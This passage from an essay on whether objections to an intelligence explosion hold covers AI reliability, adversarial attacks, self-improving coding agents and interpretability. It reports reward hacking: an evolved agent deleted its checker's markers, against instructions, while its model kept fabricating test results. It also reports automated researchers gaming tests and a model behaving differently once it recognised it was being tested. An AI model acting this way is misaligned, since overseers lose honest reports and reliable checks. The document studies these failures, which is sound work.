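This unevenness can limit an intelligence explosion even if no skill is permanently out of reach. In Hanson's example, a task takes equal time in each of 100 modules. If AI did the work of 90 modules instantly and people did the other 10 at their usual speed, the task would go ten times as fast. Making AI even better at the 90 would not speed it up further.

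### Learning on the job

Nick Bostrom told Business Insider, in remarks quoted by The Week, that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacks continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from experience. He compared current systems to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job."

The difficulty arises because each weight in a network contributes to many skills, so an update that reduces the error on new material can damage old skills. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old material into the training, but doing this after every working day is expensive, so they normally leave the weights fixed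 once a model is in use.

Models can keep notes on what they learn. Seth Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that stores what it learns as written entries and revises them after it finishes a level or loses a game. It rates its confidence in each entry from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something it has confirmed repeatedly. In a robot test, each model had five practice runs at a task and could save instructions for later.

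Astra's scores show how much a good memory can help within a single game. But a research project may last months, and notes can't preserve a skill that nobody can put into words, such as Polanyi's example of cycling. Naam says even the most powerful models struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience.

Recursive self-improvement doesn't strictly require continual learning, because each new model can train on records of the work that earlier ones did. Each model may remain like Bostrom's recruit on the first day of work, but a better one trained on those records can soon replace it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 in the robot test, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released less than three months earlier. The loop would run more slowly without continual learning, because a lesson that one model learns during a project can't reach the weights until the next round of training.

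## Does AI still break when conditions change slightly?

A system can do many kinds of task and still be brittle. The expert systems of the 1980s were brittle, since a case outside their rules could lead to an absurd diagnosis. Critics have said the same of neural networks, because they sometimes fail on inputs that look almost identical to ones they handle well.

Brittleness would threaten self-improvement because AI research is largely a series of slightly unfamiliar tasks. A system designing its successor might write thousands of lines of code and run hundreds of experiments, each based on the results of earlier ones. If it misses an early mistake, all the later work relies on a false result. Self-improvement then stalls, or produces a successor that is worse than expected.

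### Small errors over many steps

LeCun's calculation about tokens also applies to the steps of a project. If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p, and any error is fatal, the project succeeds with probability pⁿ. A system that is 99 percent reliable at each step will finish 100 steps about 37 percent of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the longest task, H, that a model can complete with a success rate of s:

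H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. For the same chance of success, the task can be 693 steps long at 99.9 percent reliability and 6,931 steps at 99.99 percent. Improving from 99 to 99.9 percent would look trivial on a short test, but it makes it feasible to do tasks ten times as long.

To measure this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named a series of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors came at a constant rate, it made about one per 10,000 steps.

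But the rate isn't always constant. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of a conversation, models that answered without first reasoning made more mistakes of their own, and larger models were just as susceptible. The models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model answer each step several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

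p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Here is what that does for a model that is 99 percent reliable:

| Lead required, k | Errors per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | Over 99.99% | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, made all of those moves correctly when a move had to lead by three votes to be chosen.

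The calculation treats each vote as independent. If a model misunderstands a step the same way every time, more votes won't correct the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by throwing out answers that were too long or badly formatted, which tended to come from confused reasoning, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. They also gave the model the strategy and divided the task into single moves, whereas a researcher rarely knows the steps in advance.

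Checking the final result is another way to correct errors. If a project succeeds 37 percent of the time and a reliable test can identify the successes, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success about 99 percent of the time. Whether brittleness stops an intelligence explosion therefore depends more on whether a system can detect its failures than on how often it fails.

### Altered photographs

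In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier misidentify almost any photograph by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In a well-known case from 2014, a similar change made a network 99 percent confident that a panda it had correctly identified was a gibbon.

The attack uses the same calculus as training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. Tiny changes add up because there are so many pixels. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 brightness values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each brightness by 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, is too little to see, but if every change raises the total, the total goes up by 6.

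Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image designed to fool one network often fooled others, even ones trained on different photographs. Voting can't fix this kind of shared mistake. The main defense is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data with their correct labels. It helps, but image classifiers were still vulnerable more than a decade later.

These failures require an attacker who chooses every change carefully. Random changes of the same size rarely matter, so adversarial examples are stronger evidence that networks process images differently from people than that the networks will fail in ordinary use.

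### Beating a Go program without playing well

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such a weakness even in Go, where weaknesses seem much harder to find because programs play far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by having it practice against a fixed copy. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, though it was not a good player in general.

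The most effective attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around an enemy group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help, and it also works on other Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well this and two other defenses worked:

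- **Practice from dangerous positions:** KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But after further training that took 8 percent as much computation as the defense, the attacker won 92 percent of games with a slight variation of its old strategy.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense:** After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained with. A newly trained attacker, which used less than 5 percent as much computation as the defender, beat it 81 percent of the time.
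- **A different network design:** Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, and the same kind of attack still worked.

The defenses did make attacks harder. When KataGo searched much further ahead, the best attack on the 2024 version won only 56 percent of games. But KataGo learned to deal with the particular rings it had seen, not the general idea that a ring can be captured, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

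This is strong evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a simple blind spot. Blind spots can also matter in AI research, even though it has no opponent to exploit them. If a system searches through thousands of designs for the one that a neural network rates highest, it may pick one that the network overrates because of a blind spot. Testing the design would expose the mistake, unless the test has the same weakness.

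### Kiwis and other distractions

Ordinary edits to a problem can cause language models to make errors. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They turned each problem into a template and filled it with new names and numbers in 50 different ways, without changing the reasoning needed to solve it.

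Of the 25 models tested, 21 did noticeably better on the original problems than on typical new versions, perhaps because some of the originals had been in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One small Google model scored over 12 points higher on its best set of variations than on its worst. The score of GPT-4o, one of the stronger models of the time, barely dropped.

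Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted five. Clauses like this lowered the worst-affected model's accuracy by about 65 points. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by about 17.

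Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically, but the results don't require such a strong conclusion. School problems seldom include useless facts, so a model may assume that every fact matters, as a pupil might. This is still a weakness, because research problems come with many irrelevant facts. But the models tested are two years old, and the stronger ones lost less accuracy, which suggests that part of the problem was temporary.

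### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Mirzadeh and several of the same colleagues published another paper on the subject, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which made headlines well beyond AI research. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make gradually harder, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

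Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles got harder, then collapsed to nearly zero, at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, models began to reason less on harder puzzles, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. He made three main criticisms. Long solutions could exceed the limit on a model's output, and one model had written that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked the models for a program that prints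 the solution for 15 disks, rather than for the moves themselves, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and the largest towers but stood by their conclusion. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before reaching any limit on output. Lawsen, after correcting his arithmetic, put that limit at 12 or 13 disks. On River Crossing, the models failed with as few as three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

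*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) later tested both sides' claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the output limit could not explain the failure. But it easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

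A small, steady error rate can also cause a sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting through 100 moves without an error, which means an error rate of 0.7 percent per move. It will solve five disks 81 percent of the time, eight disks 17 percent of the time and ten disks less than once in 1,000 attempts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found support for this kind of explanation by giving models an explicit rule and a tower of ten disks with scrambled labels, then asking for longer and longer sequences of moves. Accuracy declined as it would if small random errors accumulated.

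A steady error rate doesn't explain all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Still, the models could write a correct program, which suggests that they understood the puzzle but had trouble carrying out the solution. Shojaee and colleagues object that using a program doesn't show reasoning. That is a fair point about testing reasoning, but an intelligence explosion depends on what a system can do with all its tools.

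### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures reliability on more realistic tasks. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't show how long the model can work, since models are usually several times faster than people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

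The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. In 2025, METR estimated these values:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled between the two models, but the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. According to the formula for H, if failures came at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80 percent horizon would always be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the actual figure.

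One reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people also exaggerates the gap. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, though it was unsure of both numbers. Corrections of that size would put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at about 3 hours 20 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at about 32 minutes, still a large gap.

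The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The collection has too few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

AI models' success on long tasks is good evidence against extreme brittleness. METR's longer tasks involve work such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem, so a model that broke at every small surprise could not complete them. If a five-hour task has 300 steps, one for each minute, a model that completes half of such tasks must either get 99.8 percent of the steps right or correct its mistakes along the way.

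A model with a five-hour horizon still fails at half of the five-hour tasks. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse when the work is messier. Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR (2026) says they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects that horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others.

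### The same task, five times

A success rate doesn't measure whether a model succeeds on the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The group, which is based at Princeton and includes Narayanan, had each model attempt 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks five times each.

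The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A model with an 80 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.36, while a model that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. Both have the same accuracy, but the second model is easier to work with because people can learn which tasks to give it.

All the models had low consistency, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that, with all their measures combined, reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on the more open-ended assistant tasks.

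They also changed the conditions on purpose, making the models' tools fail a fifth of the time, renaming database fields and altering date formats. Most models coped well with these changes, though an expert system would not have. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still caused trouble for many models, but less for the newest.

The most important result for self-improvement is about whether models can recognize their own failures. After each task, the researchers asked the model how confident it was. Newer models' average confidence matched their success rate more closely than older models' did. But on the assistant tasks, newer models were no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some recent models were worse. Such a model can correctly estimate that it fails a third of its tasks but can't identify which ones.

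The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and changing the setup greatly improved some models' scores on ARC-AGI-3. AI research is also easier to check than customer service, because a developer can see whether code runs and whether a new model's scores rise. Where such checks exist, a developer can tolerate an inconsistent system. But these checks are weakest for the errors that matter most, such as a flawed experiment that gives a plausible result.

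Deep learning has therefore weakened this objection less than the one about narrowness. Models are far less brittle than expert systems, but they still fail on some versions of tasks they can do, often without detecting the failure. The argument that brittleness prevents an intelligence explosion from beginning now depends on errors that neither the system nor its tests detect.

The objection would be nearly refuted if AI systems repeatedly completed months-long research projects under varied instructions and flagged nearly all of their own failures before a person checked the work. It would be stronger if 50 percent horizons kept growing while 80 percent horizons stayed flat, as they nearly did between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, or if systems doing research alone kept reporting improvements that other laboratories couldn't reproduce.

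## Must designers understand the system they improve?

Engineers who understand a machine can often predict how it will fail before testing it. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and some skeptics argue that self-improvement therefore can't work. Allen and Greaves thought researchers needed a general theory of cognition to build human-level AI at all. The objection here is that anyone, human or machine, who wants to improve a particular system must first know how it works. A system that improves itself would then have to understand itself, and many people doubt that any mind can do that completely.

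Igor Aleksander demanded complete self-knowledge in his commentary on Chalmers's paper, although he knew that machines could learn. He was an engineer who had built one of the first commercial pattern-recognition machines based on neural networks.

### Can a mind understand itself?

One argument that a mind can't understand itself is that a complete description of it would take up as much room as the mind does, leaving nothing to read the description with. This may be true of brains, but it fails for computers. A short program can print its own source code in full. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk. A model that can open files could look up any of its own weights there, whereas a person can't look up the strength of their own synapses.

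A list of 70 billion numbers isn't an explanation, though. In a better version of the argument, a mind can store its own description but probably can't work out what all the parts do together. A mind powerful enough to understand a simple network would have a more complicated network of its own, and the same would be true of any mind powerful enough to understand that one.

A designer can improve a system without understanding all of it at once. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but engineers still improve airliners because each can work on one part and rely on the known behavior of the rest. Many copies of an AI system could divide the work in the same way. Neural networks are harder than airliners to divide into parts with known behavior, so this argument is weaker for a network's weights than for the ordinary software around them.

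### Proof before change

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, designed a self-improving program that meets the demand for understanding in its strictest form. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is worth making:

1. The program starts with some method of solving problems, which may be a poor one, and a second part that searches for proofs.
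2. It also contains axioms that describe the computer, the environment, the program's own code and its goal. A typical goal is to maximize u, the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.
3. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now leads to a higher u than leaving the code alone.
4. When it finds one, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

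The comparison in the third step is hard to pass because the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. If the program keeps its current code, the search continues and may find something better. The design also shows that self-reference is not an obstacle in principle, since the axioms describe the program that contains them.

Kurt Gödel, after whom the machine is named, proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to pass up some useful changes even with unlimited computing power, and many more with a realistic amount. Schmidhuber wasn't worried, because if no proof of a change's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either." This is the least convincing step in the paper, because people improve software every day without proving that their changes are useful.

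In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, Schmidhuber said that Gödel machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers was more cautious because their implementation lagged far behind the theory. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible implementation until capable language models arrived, and the systems that followed no longer required proof that a change to themselves would be beneficial.

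### Test instead of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explained why they dropped the requirement that a system prove a change beneficial before making it. The effect of giving a coding system a new tool for running tests, for example, depends on how the language model inside it reacts. The tool may only confuse the model, even though a programmer might expect it to help. Researchers can't derive the effect from axioms, but they can test it by trying the tool.

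Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it work on code. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round goes as follows:

1. A search program picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a feature to add.
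3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. In the main experiment it started with 10, and the best agents went on to 200.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The last rule mattered because two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

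Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two tests. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. They also checked whether the improvements carried over to the other test and to other language models:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
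| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

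In a control experiment, the first agent made all the modifications, even as the agents it produced got better. Progress was quick at first and then tapered off. So the improved agents were also better at making improvements, which the loop in an intelligence explosion requires.

The system could read its own Python code and the records of its failures, and it used both to choose what to try. It had no information about the weights of the language model it relied on, and it didn't need any to improve itself.

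The system didn't improve the model's weights either, which is the main limit on the result. Because training is so expensive, Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed and left letting the system rewrite its own training code to future work. The rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive were also fixed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the best proprietary ones.

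These restrictions vary between systems. The earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can both edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

### Alchemy and divine benevolence

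Human designers of neural networks work in much the same way. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize for an influential older paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said in his speech, as Synced (2017) reported. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he was criticizing researchers for accumulating tricks that worked well in practice but that they barely understood. Rahimi didn't deny that the tricks worked, and alchemists also made useful discoveries.

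In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun found Rahimi's complaint insulting and wrong. He answered that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticizing James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, whose theory of heat engines appeared in 1824, 55 years after Watt patented his improved engine. LeCun also thought the demand for theory had done real damage. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

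The comparison makes deep learning seem a little better understood than it is, because Watt could at least take his engine apart and see what each piece did. But the two men were arguing about whether it was acceptable to build things without understanding them. Neither doubted that researchers were doing so, or that the results kept improving.

The best-known example comes from Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), he tried new versions of a layer found in every transformer. The usual version multiplies its input by a grid of weights, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second grid. Shazeer's versions multiply the input by two grids separately, then multiply the two results together so that one can turn the other up or down, before applying the final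 grid. To make up for the extra grid, he shrank all three by a third, which kept the number of weights and the amount of computation the same.

The standard layer reached a loss of 1.677 and one of the new ones, SwiGLU, reached 1.636. This means the model with SwiGLU gave the right answer about 4 percent more probability on average (in the geometric mean). The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because in shorter training runs the gap was about ten times the normal variation between runs of the standard layer. Shazeer had no explanation for why the new layers worked better. "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence," he wrote. Meta later used SwiGLU in its Llama models.

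A year later, Shazeer and other researchers automated the search for improvements. *Primer* (So, Mańke et al.) describes how their program searched through the basic operations that make up a transformer and found a variant that takes less compute to train than the original. One of the variant's most useful changes was simply to square the output of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

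### Improvements made by machines

AlphaEvolve applies this kind of search to the computers it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centers and made one of the operations used to train Gemini 23 percent faster. By Google's own figures, the new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of its computing resources worldwide, and the faster operation cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose its changes, so it sped up the training of later versions of the model it depends on.

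The two figures are consistent if that operation takes up about a twentieth of the training time. They also show that each round of this particular loop yields only a small gain. If every new version of Gemini enabled AlphaEvolve to save another 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 versions.

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is readable code, so Google's engineers can inspect and debug it. But in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can use such a circuit without the intuition needed to design it, provided they can verify that it computes the right thing.

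Anthropic tracks its own models with a small task of this kind, asking them to speed up code that trains a small language model. By Anthropic's measurements, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code run 4 times faster. The original code was very inefficient, whereas Google's engineers had already tuned the operation that AlphaEvolve improved by 23 percent. The results show how quickly models have become good at finding inefficiencies, but they are weak evidence of how fast AI research as a whole is moving.

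In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave its models the research problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to teach it. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct answers to learn from. Two human researchers spent a week adapting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work. Their best method carried over well to new mathematics problems and less well to coding. When Anthropic tried it on one of its full-sized models, it made no significant difference.

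Together, these cases refute the claim that a designer must fully understand a system to improve it. For years people have improved systems without fully understanding them, and machines now do so too. Most of the improvements machines have made so far are to code and training methods, where changes are easy to test, not to the design of whole frontier models.

### What trial and error needs

A designer who doesn't know why a change works still needs a reliable way to tell whether it does. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's users typically supply the test that scores its candidate solutions. Writing a good test can take most of the effort. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. They had to understand the problem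 very well to do this, even if they didn't understand how AlphaEvolve reached its answers.

Luck can also inflate an agent's score. If 80 equally good agents each solve half of all tasks in the long run, and each attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will score about 65 percent. A careless experimenter would mistake that score for a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by retesting the leading agents on more tasks, which is one reason a run took two weeks.

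For changes to large models, cost is the bigger problem. If one idea in 20 helps, a designer who guesses at random needs 20 experiments for each success, and nobody can afford 20 frontier training runs to find one improvement. Understanding reduces the number of guesses. Yang and Hu's work on training settings did this by letting engineers tune a small model in place of a large one. So a lack of understanding may slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

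The most serious difficulty is that a search finds whatever raises the score, which may not be what its designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they tried to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing out the results of tests it had never run, as it sometimes did in long sessions. They had the agent's software put special markers in its logs whenever it actually used a tool. If the model imitated those markers in its own text, a checking program counted that as a fabrication. They then let the system evolve, with a maximum score of 2.

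One line of agents reached 1.67 by honest means, such as removing made-up results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had deleted, against instructions, the markers the checker looked for, while the model went on fabricating results. The researchers had already hidden the checker's code from the agents because they had seen more of this behavior when the code was visible.

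Anthropic's automated researchers also gamed their tests. On mathematics problems, one skipped the weak teacher and used the most common answer because it was usually right. On a coding problem, another ran the code against some tests and read off the answers. People caught these tricks because they could read what the systems had done and see that it defeated the purpose of the task. If a successor gamed its test in a way nobody could read, the result would look like progress.

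### Looking inside

Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally. It could reveal whether a change raised a score for the right reason. It can explain tiny networks almost completely. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained one to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and found that it turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations using trigonometry.

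Researchers can only partly explain how large models work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Its mistake about its own workings seems to support Aleksander, but it still got the sum right. The researchers also reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours to analyze.

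Partial answers can still be useful. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, some of them using interpretability. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Later that year, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognize tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the company's safety tests, so its ordinary scores had probably overstated its safety.

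No existing method can show that a large model lacks a dangerous goal, because the goal could be in a part of the model that nobody has explained. This limitation matters more for safety than for capability. A developer who wants a better model needs it to improve on average, and tests measure averages well, but safety often depends on rare failures. A model that passes 1,000 safety tests could still fail 3 times in 1,000, since a model with that failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. At a million requests a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures.

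Zhang and colleagues warn that, over successive generations, a self-improvement loop could amplify any flaw its tests don't cover, while the systems become harder to understand. Returning to proofs wouldn't solve this, because a Gödel machine proves only that a change serves its goal as written. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the loop to make each generation more transparent than the last. That might work, but it would need a score for transparency, and the agents might learn to game that as well.

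A company that refused to train a successor until it understood its current model would slow self-improvement to the pace of interpretability research. Chalmers would class such a refusal as a defeater, a decision not to proceed, and the refusal would slow only the companies that made it.

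## Were the objections answered, or only the tests set for them?

The coding agent that deleted its checker's markers got a perfect score even though the model inside it kept fabricating results. Much of the evidence against the older objections also consists of scores, so a skeptic can reasonably ask what those scores prove.

When a machine passes a test of something critics said machines couldn't do, the objection may have been false. But the test may instead have been a poor proxy, one that a machine can pass without having the ability in question. The designers of the Winograd schemas decided this about their own test. The machine may also have seen the answers during training, which can spoil even a well-designed test.

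### Seeing the answers in advance

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train on much of the public internet, where researchers publish their tests and other people discuss the solutions. Contamination can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't memorized the answers word for word.

Researchers have several ways to detect whether a model has trained on a test. A developer can search the training data for the test questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Outsiders can write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores drop, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with school arithmetic. Test designers can put a "canary string", a unique run of random characters, in their files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that can recite it has probably trained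 on the test. Researchers can also prompt a model to see whether it reproduces the test questions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that relied on this last method. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, each based on a bug that programmers have since fixed. A model receives the bug report and the old code and writes a repair, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and remove the bad ones. When the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault.

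The auditors found two faults, one that lowers scores and one that raises them. They took 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 59.4 percent of them, the tests or the instructions had serious flaws. For example, one hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another problem, the report describes one bug, but the tests check for three. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16 percent of the whole set, so a model working only from the instructions would struggle to score much above 84 percent.

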